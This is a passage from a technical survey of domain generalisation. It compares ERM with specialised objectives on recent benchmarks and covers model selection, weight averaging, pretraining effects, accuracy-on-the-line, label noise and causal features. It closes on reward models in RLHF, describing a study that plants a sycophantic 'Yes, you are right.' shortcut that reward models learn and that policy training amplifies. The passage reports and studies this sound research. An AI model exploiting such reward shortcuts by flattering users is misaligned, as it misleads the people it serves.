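Even on the measure that emphasises reviewers for whom the model performs poorly, Group DRO did worse than ERM, and LISA's lead of 0.5 points over ERM is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.8 in ERM's score. The training set has more than a thousand domains, with nearly 200 reviews in each on average, so a shortage of domains can't explain these results as it might for PACS, which has only a handful.

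### Has the result held?

Two large studies from 2026 repeated the comparison on other kinds of data. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) study models that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialised methods on 95 combinations of training and test domains, using 7,402 networks. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, chose the best using validation data from the training domains, and averaged its results over three random seeds. They also trained a model on each test domain to estimate the accuracy achievable there.

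| Task | Inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | Video, sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters | Video, sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | Vibration, sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Video, sound, text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

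Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is consistently best. The results clearly support the second conclusion, since MBCD is best in the first row but comes last on motor faults, below ERM. Support for the first is less clear. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test results exaggerates what a developer would gain, but the gains don't depend on doing so. MOOSA beat ERM's mean accuracy in all ten comparisons with several training domains (four combinations of inputs on each of the two action datasets, plus the other two tasks), by 3.5 points on average. CMRF and JAT also beat it in all ten. Eight of the ten comparisons share two datasets, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would be, but they still favour these three methods over ERM.

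These gains are weak evidence about the objectives in earlier sections, because most of the methods address a problem specific to mixed inputs, in which one input, usually video, dominates training and the model makes little use of the rest. MOOSA, for instance, adds training tasks such as reconstructing the features of one input from another. JAT, the method closest to domain-adversarial training, gained 1.9 points on average.

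Motor fault diagnosis, where the domains are four operating conditions of a motor, is the clearest exception to the tie with ERM. With the first condition held out of training, ERM reached 42.3% accuracy and MOOSA 51.1%, while a model trained in that condition reached 99.8%. The recordings therefore contain almost everything needed to identify the fault, so noisy labels don't explain the other models' low accuracy. The 99.8% result doesn't show whether any model could find the right rule without data from that condition.

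The more accurate methods weren't always better in other ways that matter in use. CMRF was slightly more accurate than ERM on the second task, but it was the worst of the nine methods at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Blurring the video lowered every method's accuracy by 8 to 13 points and changed the ranking.

The second study, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026), tests the objectives more directly. The task is to recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from three seconds of a phone's motion data. The domains are either six datasets, which differ in users, devices and procedures, or four positions of the phone on the body. Napoli and Borin trained four kinds of network with ERM and twelve alternatives, including CORAL, Group DRO and V-REx, and tuned each method's settings using only the training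 domains.

No alternative was significantly better than ERM on average in either case. Across datasets, the best alternative, ERM++, gained a non-significant 0.8 points, and several others were significantly worse than ERM. The objectives were riskier without tuning. Over all the settings tried, with both kinds of domain pooled, V-REx beat ERM in only 34% of runs and was 4.6 points worse on average. A non-significant difference doesn't prove two methods are equal, but a large, dependable advantage would probably have shown up.

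### Selecting a model without target data

All of these results depend on how the researchers chose among trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for this choice, because the choice also requires an assumption about the new domain. Validating on examples from the training domains assumes that the new domain resembles them, while leaving out each training domain in turn assumes that all domains are random draws from the same population. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use validation on the test domain only as a reference, and they allow it only once per trial, at the end of training, because unlimited access would let someone train on the test domain.

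On the six datasets other than Coloured MNIST, ERM averaged 69.5% with the first rule, 68.7% with the second and 70.7% with the third. The second rule seems closest to the real problem, but it reduces the number of training domains. If a dataset has four domains and one is hidden for testing, leaving out another means training on only two, and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three.

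Better selection would therefore add little on most natural-image datasets, but Terra Incognita is an exception. ERM scored 47.2% there with the first selection rule and 52.7% with the third. That 5.5-point gain is larger than any gain from changing the objective on this dataset under the first rule.

Napoli and Borin studied selection within a single training run. They saved 100 versions of the network per run, one every 100 steps, and compared the version with the best validation accuracy in the training domains with the version that did best in the test domain. For ten strong combinations of objective, pretraining and architecture, the average gain over plain ERM across datasets was 2.3 points when versions were selected by validation accuracy and 4.3 when they were selected by test accuracy. Across phone positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6. Selecting by validation accuracy therefore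 achieved 53% of the apparently available gain across datasets and 26% across phone positions.

These percentages probably exaggerate the room for improvement, because the highest of 100 noisy test scores is partly due to luck and the same data were used to choose the version and to score it. Plain ERM would also gain from choosing the version this way. But training seems to produce good versions of a network that go unrecognised, and changing the objective does not fix this by itself.

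### Training length, weight averaging and flat minima

If the choice of objective moves scores so little, the obvious next question is what moves them more. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept the ordinary average loss and changed how they trained the network:

1. Train until validation accuracy in the training domains stops improving, then lower the learning rate and continue. Stop the third time that progress stalls.
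2. Start again and train for the same length on the training and validation images together, so that no labelled data go to waste.
3. Use better pretrained weights as the starting point.
4. Train only the new final layer at first. Its random initial weights would otherwise send large, noisy gradients into the pretrained layers and damage their features.
5. Use the average of the network's weights over the course of training, instead of the final weights.

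The results below are for a ResNet-50, averaged over DomainBed's five natural-image datasets. SWAD is another form of weight averaging, and MIRO penalises differences between the model's features and the pretrained ones.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2% |
| ERM with CORAL | 64.5% |
| ERM with SWAD | 66.9% |
| ERM with CORAL and SWAD | 67.3% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 69.4% |

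Weight averaging adds 2.7 points to ERM, while CORAL adds 0.3 without averaging and 0.4 with it. Retraining on the validation images accounts for 1.2 points of the ERM++ result. The comparison with older methods is not quite fair because ERM++ starts from stronger weights, which might improve those methods too.

To see why averaging weights can help, suppose a model has one weight, w, its loss is w², and training jumps between w = 1 and w = −1. Both values have a loss of 1, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 0. More generally, averaged weights tend to lie in the middle of a flat minimum, a low-loss region where the loss rises slowly in every direction. Flatness could matter in a new domain because the best weights there will be slightly different. If they lie a distance δ away and the loss has curvature h, the extra loss is about ½·h·δ², which is smaller when the minimum is flatter (smaller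 h).

This argument assumes that the new domain moves the best weights by the same distance whether the minimum is flat or sharp. Other explanations are possible. The average includes weights from early in training, which are close to the pretrained ones, so averaging limits how much pretrained knowledge the network loses. Averaging also works somewhat like combining the predictions of several networks. The accuracy gains alone can't separate these effects.

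Forgetting seems to be a serious problem for larger networks. With the larger ViT-B network, ordinary ERM averaged 61.1% accuracy, less than with the ResNet-50. ERM++ averaged 78.6%, and on Terra Incognita it raised accuracy from 35.3% to 67.4%. These gains again reflect both better training and different pretrained weights.

In Napoli and Borin's activity-recognition study, ERM++ was more useful in combination than alone. The study also tested DDG, which changes the architecture so that the network can adjust its filters to each input. Across datasets, DDG alone gained 1.4 points and ERM++ alone gained 0.8, while the two together gained 2.9. Across phone positions, the best combination added pretraining without labels and gained 4.9. Developers should expect somewhat smaller gains, because these combinations were the best of 260, ranked by accuracy in the test domains. But DDG's contribution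 is unlikely to be luck, since all ten of the best combinations across datasets include it.

### Pretraining as an explanation

Pretraining has changed benchmark scores more than any of these objectives has. In DomainBed, ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 85.7% on PACS. Zhu and colleagues reached 98.6% without a domain generalisation objective, by training only a linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP model pretrained to match web images with their captions.

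Dong and colleagues used CLIP without any training on their data. On actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, it reached 91.1%, which is 20 points above the best specialised method and close to the 92.8% of a model trained on the test domain. But on kitchen actions filmed by the person performing them, the best of five general models reached only 39.7%, against 59.8% for ERM. This is plausibly because the web has many cartoons and far fewer first-person cooking videos. If so, CLIP had already seen cartoons in its own training, even though the benchmark treats them as a new domain.

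Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested two versions of this explanation. CLIP turns both images and texts into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. They computed two scores for each test image in DomainBed's natural-image datasets:

- The similarity score compares the image with its nearest neighbour among 400 million images from the web, of the kind used for pretraining.
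- The alignment score compares the image with a text that names its correct label, such as "a photo of a dog", before any training on the benchmark.

They then trained a model on the benchmark's training domains with a recent method and measured its accuracy on test images with different scores. The similarity score predicted accuracy only weakly, so having seen a similar image in training was not enough for the model to classify a test image correctly. The alignment score predicted accuracy strongly. Accuracy was close to zero on images with the lowest alignment scores and almost perfect on those with the highest.

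Teterwak and colleagues used the alignment score to split the test images into "in-pretraining" (0.21 to 0.4) and "out-of-pretraining" (0.15 to 0.21). They discarded images below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often had the label written in the picture. Current methods did very well on the in-pretraining images, sometimes beating a model trained on the test domain, but all of them did poorly on the out-of-pretraining images. CLIPood did slightly worse there than a combination of two older methods, MIRO and weight averaging.

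The names of the two sets are a little misleading, because the images are split by how well the pretrained model already matched them to their labels, not by whether they resemble the pretraining data. An image may score low because it is blurred, ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make it hard for any method. Some wrong labels probably remain just above the cut-off of 0.15. Still, the result suggests that much of the apparent progress on DomainBed has come from preserving what the pretrained model could already do, and that there has been much less progress on images where it needed to learn something.

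### Pooled and domain-informed ERM

Zhu and colleagues argue that ERM does well on the usual image benchmarks because these have covariate shift, where a single classifier can be right in every domain, so pooling the data loses nothing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly observed that, in all their datasets except Coloured MNIST, knowing the domain probably reveals nothing about an image's label. Under concept shift, the right label depends on the domain as well as the input, and pooled ERM can't use information about the domain.

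Let M be what the developer knows about a domain when the model is in use, such as the age of the person whose judgement it should predict. Pooled ERM learns a function f(x), while domain-informed ERM minimises the same average loss but learns a function f(x, m). The lowest error rates that the two can reach satisfy

E[γ(X, M) · D] ≤ R_pooled − R_informed ≤ E[D].

Here D is 1 if the best pooled predictor and the best informed predictor choose different labels, and 0 if they agree. The margin γ is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, given x and m. Domain information therefore helps most when it often changes the prediction and makes the new prediction nearly certain. Under covariate shift it never changes the prediction, so the gain is zero.

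Suppose that 90% of strict annotators and 20% of lenient ones would call a certain comment toxic, and that the two kinds are equally common. The pooled probability of "toxic" is 55%, so the best pooled prediction is "toxic", which is wrong 45% of the time. An informed predictor outputs "toxic" for strict annotators and "not toxic" for lenient ones, and is wrong 15% of the time. The two predictors disagree only for the lenient half of annotators, where the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The lower bound is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which equals the actual gain of 0.45 − 0.15.

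In this argument, a predictor beats pooled ERM by using an input besides the comment. IRM, CORAL and Group DRO all produce predictors that use only the comment, and no such predictor can have an average error below 45%. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect them to beat pooled ERM under concept shift either, at least on average accuracy in domains drawn from the same population.

The experiments compare the two versions of ERM on three kinds of data:

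| Data | Extra input | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences, judged by many annotators | Annotator's demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Amazon reviews from WILDS | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, features from a small DINOv3 model | Short description of the style | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| PACS, features from a large CLIP model | Short description of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

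The first dataset has strong concept shift. Of five people who judged one sentence about old people's appearance, two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative, so no single answer is right for more than two of them. The training set has 59,235 sentences and 1,481 annotators, and the test set has 1,419 sentences and 878 annotators. The other objectives didn't help, as expected from the theory. IRM reached 48.1%, CORAL 48.4% and Group DRO 49.1%.

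The jump to 90.5% accuracy may not hold for new annotators. Zhu and colleagues describe the Amazon test reviewers as unseen in training but don't say this of the annotators. The profile lists a dozen attributes, including income, politics and where the person grew up, which together could identify an individual. If the same people appear in the training and test sets, the model may have learned their personal habits.

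The Amazon result doesn't have this problem, but the gain is only 1.2 points, about equal to the uncertainty in the pooled score (1.1 points). Either reviewers differ less in how they turn opinions into stars than the annotators differ in their judgements, or 20 reviews without ratings give little information about those habits. The extra reviews are also unlabelled data from the new domain, so using them is closer to domain adaptation as defined in the first section. Zhu and colleagues respond that the earliest work on domain generalisation allowed such information.

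The PACS results fit the theory less directly, because under covariate shift the extra input should not help at all. Zhu and colleagues show that it can help a model that is too simple. Suppose one domain has inputs between 0 and 2, with the label changing from negative to positive at x = 1, and another has inputs between 4 and 6, with the same change at x = 5. A linear classifier given only x has a single threshold, so it must be wrong on half of one domain. If it is also given the domain, it can use a different threshold for each. A more flexible classifier can fit both changes from x alone. In all three families of pretrained models they tried, the gain on PACS was smaller with the larger model.

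Coloured MNIST shows how much a model could gain in principle from information about the domain. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. If colour agrees with the label a share c of the time, then shape and colour agree with each other on a share 0.25 + 0.5·c of the images, which can be counted without labels. This share is 70% and 65% in the two training domains and 30% in the test domain, so c = 0.10 in the test domain. A model that inferred this could predict the opposite of what the colour indicates and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a perfect digit classifier. But it would have to learn the relation from two training domains whose shares differ by only five percentage points, then extrapolate to a test domain 35 points below the nearer one.

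## Whether real shifts between domains penalise shortcuts

ERM may match the other objectives on most benchmarks because using shortcuts doesn't reduce a model's accuracy in those benchmarks' new domains. Researchers can check this without testing any new objective, by training many models and comparing each one's accuracy in the training domains with its accuracy in a new domain. If the shortcuts that raise accuracy in the training domains lower it in the new one, the models that are most accurate in the training domains should tend to be less accurate in the new domain.

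### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that, on many datasets, models with higher accuracy on held-out data from the training domain usually had higher accuracy in the new domain too. This held across different architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

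The pattern is called accuracy on the line because the models lie close to a straight line on a suitable scale. Formally, there are constants a and ε, with ε small, such that every model satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the training domain) − a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the new domain)| ≤ ε.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If a = 2 and ε = 0, one model's accuracy falls from 97.7% in the training domain to 84.1% in the new one, and another's falls from 84.1% to 69.1%. The first model is still more accurate in the new domain.

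Many researchers inferred that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, since a shortcut that raised accuracy in training and lowered it elsewhere would make the line slope downwards. This would also explain ERM's strength on DomainBed, because the best model for the old domains would also be the best for a new one.

Coloured MNIST shows what the slope depends on. Take models that follow colour on a random share s of the images and read the shape perfectly on the rest. Their accuracy is (1 − s) · 75% + s · 85% on the pooled training domains. In a new domain the 85% becomes c, the share of images on which colour agrees with the label:

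| | Shape only (s = 0) | Half and half (s = 0.5) | Colour only (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| New domain, c = 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| New domain, c = 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| New domain, c = 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

When c is 80%, the models lie on a rising line, even though they differ only in how much they use a shortcut. The line slopes downwards only when c is below 75%, the accuracy of the stable feature.

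### Which benchmarks can reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the rising lines come from the choice of test data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, such a shift must either reverse the relation between the non-causal features and the label or make it much weaker relative to the noise. In the table above, c = 10% is a reversal and c = 60% is a sufficient weakening.

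A benchmark is called misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well in the test domain. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such a benchmark can miss. In one dataset of lung images, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to use the tube as a cue. If the test patients have also been treated, the cue still works and the model scores well. The problem would show up only in tests on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

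Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found accuracy on the line in most of them, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the training domains also tended to have higher accuracy in new ones. ERM's results on those datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well it performs when shortcuts are harmful. Few datasets met the conditions for testing this. To find more, they suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic.

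Coloured MNIST meets the conditions when the test domain has reversed colours, but this also depends on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added another training domain to the usual ones. The methods' worst-case accuracy stayed far from their median when colour had its usual direction in the added domain, but the gap almost closed when colour was reversed there.

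The slope also depends on which models are compared. Suppose the colours are reversed in the test domain, and every model follows colour on half the images but the models differ in how well they read digits. A model that reads shapes with 60% accuracy scores 72.5% in training and 35% in the test domain, while one that reads them with 75% accuracy scores 80% and 42.5%. These models lie on a rising line, even though both score below chance in the test domain because of the shortcut. The line can disappear only if the models differ enough in how much they use the shortcut, so a rising line does not prove that a domain is harmless.

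A benchmark on the line may test robustness poorly and still be a fair sample of the shifts that occur. Developers who used only benchmarks off the line would learn which methods work when shortcuts are harmful, but not how often shortcuts do harm. Benchmarks with planted shortcuts have the same limitation.

Some natural shifts are exceptions to the line. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found negative correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance on several real-world datasets. They point out that in such cases, researchers who select models by accuracy in the training domain will miss the models that perform best out of distribution, and so may never notice the negative correlation.

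### Reversals hidden inside a test domain

A rising line for a whole test domain can conceal a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such parts:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains and measure each one's accuracy there on held-out data.
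2. Record which examples in the test domain each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of S test examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy in the training domains.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset would take far too long, so the search gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to

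minimise correlation + λ · (S − Σ sⱼ)²,

where the second term keeps the total weight close to S. Salaudeen and colleagues treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. The table shows the largest subsets they list with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Models trained | Test examples | Largest reversed subset | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
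| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray models learned from four datasets to detect any abnormality in a scan, and the test scans came from a single institution. The correlation was 0.85 over all the test scans, but −0.83 over a selected 50,000 of them (70%). (For 55,000 scans, the paper gives −0.46 in one place and −0.60 in another.) On CivilComments, the correlation was 0.98 over the full test set and −0.96 over 25,000 selected comments. PACS, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has almost no part where the correlation reverses.

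These results are compatible with the rising lines because accuracy in the whole test domain is a weighted average of accuracy on its parts. If a better model gains one point overall but loses accuracy on 70% of the scans, it must gain more than 3.3 points on the other 30%.

#### Could the search itself produce the reversal?

Salaudeen and colleagues use the fourth step to guard against chance results, since a search through 71,433 scans could find some that weaker models happened to get right. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among the results and the last 20% to measure the correlations they report. A subset built from lucky guesses would not show a reversal for new models. When they repeated the X-ray experiment with separate families of architecture for the search and the final measurement, the reversal weakened but remained. Randomly chosen subsets kept a positive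 correlation unless they were very small.

These controls rule out luck, but they don't establish that a shortcut is the cause. Wrong labels can produce a reversal that recurs in every new set of models. In a task with two labels, a model that predicts the true class 90% of the time matches a wrong label 10% of the time, while one that predicts it 70% of the time matches a wrong label 30% of the time. The better model therefore scores lower on the mislabelled examples. Differences in labelling practice would have a similar effect, and the X-ray datasets differ in their annotation guidelines.

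To rule out general difficulty and label noise, Salaudeen and colleagues examined the examples that the largest number of models got wrong, and reported correlations near zero. This control is not fully convincing. For the 1,000 hardest scans or fewer, the correlation is exactly zero, probably because every model got all of them wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. For the 7,500 hardest scans, it is −0.44, which is much weaker than the −0.98 for the OODSelect subset of the same size, but suggests that difficult or mislabelled scans account for part of the effect.

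Vision–language models used without fine-tuning on these datasets were more accurate on the selected examples when they were more accurate on data from the training domains, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If wrong labels were the whole explanation, better models of this kind should have done worse on the selected examples too. This evidence is weak because these models may also differ in accuracy on easy examples that all the specially trained models get right. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading the result as robustness, since both sets of data may be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

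The contents of some subsets fit the idea of shortcuts. On Terra Incognita, the search tended to leave out centred animals in daylight, which resemble the training images, and to keep partly hidden animals and infrared images. Models that were better overall at reading the X-rays did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest. Selecting the examples that looked least like the training data did not produce these reversals, so unfamiliar appearance alone doesn't explain them.

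The size of a subset can still exaggerate the damage. Suppose it contains 45,000 scans that every model gets right and 5,000 on which accuracy falls steadily from 60% to 40% as models improve. Accuracy on the whole subset falls only from 96% to 94%, but the correlation is close to −1 because the fall is so regular. So a reversed subset that covers 77% of the scans doesn't mean better models do worse on most kinds of scan. The preprint says that accuracy on the line is often an artefact of combining different examples. The conference abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues claims only that it can be one, which is closer to what the experiments support.

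### How label noise can reverse the line

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the positive correlation between accuracy in the training and test domains. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on a version of Coloured MNIST until they fitted every training label, then tested them on correctly labelled data in which colour was less strongly linked to the label. Accuracy in the two domains rose together when few training labels were wrong, but was negatively correlated when many were.

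They then used satellite images of 30 kinds of object, with a planted association between the object and the region of the world, and trained more than 400 networks. The results separate three cases:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Correlation between the domains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Perfect | Positive |
| Wrong with probability 0.5 | Perfect | Negative |
| Wrong with probability 0.5 | Imperfect, for example through early stopping | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

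Wrong labels therefore reversed the line only when the networks memorised them. In these datasets, the planted shortcut also seems to have been necessary.

The likely explanation is that networks memorise wrong labels using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, much as the linear model of Puli and colleagues used noise. This may do little harm in the training domain, where the effects of many small nuisance weights mostly cancel. In a new domain, the nuisance features may shift together, so that their effects no longer cancel.

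A theorem for linear classifiers makes this precise. Let k be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, τ the size of its smallest nuisance weight and M the size of its largest. A shift adds independent random amounts to the nuisance features, with spread σ, and lowers the score by an average of at least γ times the sum of the absolute nuisance weights. If C is the largest positive score in the training domain and C ≤ τγk, the shift turns any given positive prediction negative with probability at least

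1 − exp(−k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

For example, let all the nuisance weights have size 0.1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1. With 25 nuisance features, the shift lowers the average score by 1.25 and the bound is 12%. With 100, it lowers the average score by 5 and the bound is 99.97%. The average change grows in proportion to k, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √k.

More data may make this worse, because at a fixed rate of label noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier uses more nuisance features. In a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets always raised accuracy in the training domain, but when some labels were wrong, they lowered accuracy in the new domain.

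The theorem assumes that the shift pushes scores in the harmful direction. A shift that lowers every score hurts positive predictions but moves correct negative ones further from the decision threshold, although the paper extends the result to mixtures of shifts in both directions. The satellite experiment needed a very high rate of label noise and a planted shortcut, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary labelling errors reverse the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy.

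Such reversals also affect attempts to estimate accuracy without labels. When models' accuracy in a new domain is linearly related to their accuracy in the original one, the rate at which pairs of models agree usually follows a linear relation too, so developers can use agreement on unlabelled data to predict accuracy in the new domain. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that with a shortcut, both relations bend into a moon shape and agreement lies above accuracy. This makes sense because models that use the same shortcut tend to make the same mistakes. Estimates based on agreement are therefore too high in these cases.

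### Causal features against all features

If shortcuts often failed under real shifts, a model that used only the causes of its target should lose less accuracy in new domains than one that used every available feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks, each with several real domains, using tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used background knowledge to decide which features were causes of the target, and also defined a wider set that included features that were arguably causes.

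In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, both in the training domain and in the new one. The causal models also did not have a smaller drop in accuracy between the two domains.

One objection is that nobody knows the true causal graphs of these tasks, so the recorded features may not meet the conditions of the guarantee for causal predictors. For example, if a survey records people's education and age but not their health, the relation between income and the recorded causes can change from one region to another. Nastl and Hardt report that their findings are stable when some features are misclassified, but this does not address causes missing from the data. The study is therefore a weak test of the theory, but a good test of what a developer can expect from choosing plausible causes in an ordinary table.

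The shifts may also have been too small for causal features to pay off. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example that shows how much this matters. It is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

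Each noise term has variance 1, and so does each cause. In the new domain, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra shift of size t, perhaps because one symptom looks different in patients with another skin tone. X₄ still depends on the disease in the same way. The mean squared errors in the new domain are:

| Features used | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
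| Causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model with all four features beats the model with only the causes until t reaches about 2.4, which is 1.2 times the standard deviation of X₃ within a domain. It beats the model with the best stable set until t reaches about 1.2. We would expect Nastl and Hardt's results if most of their shifts were below such thresholds, but the results don't prove that they were.

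The example also shows why adding a stable effect of the target can be better than using causes alone, and why the right set is hard to find. Suppose two training domains differ only in X₁. Invariant causal prediction returns X₁ alone, and a predictor based on it has an error of 2 + t² because it misses the shift in X₂. IRM, V-REx and Group DRO all give the same model as plain training because the training data contain no sign that X₃ is unstable.

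### What a few labelled examples can add

Training data can't identify the best of these feature sets, but labelled examples from the new domain can. This makes the problem one of domain adaptation. In the worst case that Dwork and colleagues studied, a few such labels are of no help. Kostin and colleagues assume that the developer also has some causal knowledge, in the form of a list of feature sets that might be stable. They analyse a procedure for linear regression:

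1. Fit one model per feature set on the plentiful data from the training domains.
2. Fit another model using half of the labelled examples from the new domain, and discard every candidate that differs from it by more than its likely error. If no candidate is left, use this model.
3. Combine the remaining candidates using the other half of the examples, discard those too far from the combination, and repeat until the list stops shrinking.

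Whether this works depends on the gap Δ between the error of the best candidate and the errors of the others in the new domain. With M candidates and n labelled examples, and if we ignore constants, the gap must satisfy

Δ > log(M) / n.

Suppose there are 30 features, 1,000 candidate sets and a gap of 0.05, and the best candidate's error is 0.01 above the lowest any linear model could reach. The condition then requires log(1,000)/0.05 ≈ 138 labelled examples. The theorem also requires about d · log(d/α) examples for d features and a failure probability of α, which is about 192 for α = 0.05. About 192 labelled examples therefore meet both requirements and are enough to do as well as the best candidate.

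A model trained only on examples from the new domain has an excess error of about d/n, which is 0.16 with 192 examples. It would need about 3,000 examples to reduce this to 0.01, so causal knowledge cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about 16 here. Picking the candidate with the lowest measured error has a weaker guarantee, which requires a gap of √(log(M)/n), or about 2,760 examples here.

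Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when domains differ a lot. In the skin cancer example, the gap between using all four features and using the best stable set is 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.02 at t = 1.3. Choosing between them at t = 1.3 therefore requires about 40 times as many labels, but a wrong choice also does very little harm.

Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the gap. With two candidates and n below a constant divided by Δ, every algorithm has, in some cases, a substantial chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8. They leave open whether the log(M) factor is necessary for longer lists. A developer usually won't know the gap in advance, but the procedure's second step limits the risk. Once there are enough labels for the theorem to apply, the result is at worst about as good as training on the new domain's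 examples alone, even if every feature set on the list is unstable.

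## Experiments on language models and learning agents

In the experiments described so far, the model did not affect the data it was used on. A scanner, for example, produces the same scans whichever classifier processes them. By contrast, developers train language models and learning agents to produce whatever earns a high reward, so training keeps changing the data on which the reward must be accurate.

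### Reward models are classifiers of pairs

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to adapt a language model to people's preferences. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. Then developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

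P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the answer people preferred and r_l is the score of the one they rejected. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.0. The model then gives probability σ(1) = 0.73 to the choice people made, so the loss is 0.31. If people had preferred the other answer, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31.

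*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is equivalent to binary classification. The loss is the cross-entropy ℓ(m) from the second section, with the score difference as the margin m. Training therefore favours shortcuts in a reward model just as it does in an image classifier. If raters tend to prefer long answers, or answers that agree with the user, then giving such answers higher scores lowers the training loss, whether or not length and agreement make an answer better.

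### How training against the reward amplifies a shortcut

Wang and colleagues planted a shortcut of this kind. In their prompts, a user asks a question and tentatively suggests the correct answer. The preferred answer begins with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the pairs, and the rejected answer does in the other 20%. A reward model that uses only this phrase minimises its loss by adding log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the score of every answer that contains it.

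In the second stage, the language model π starts as a copy of a reference model π_ref. The aim is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

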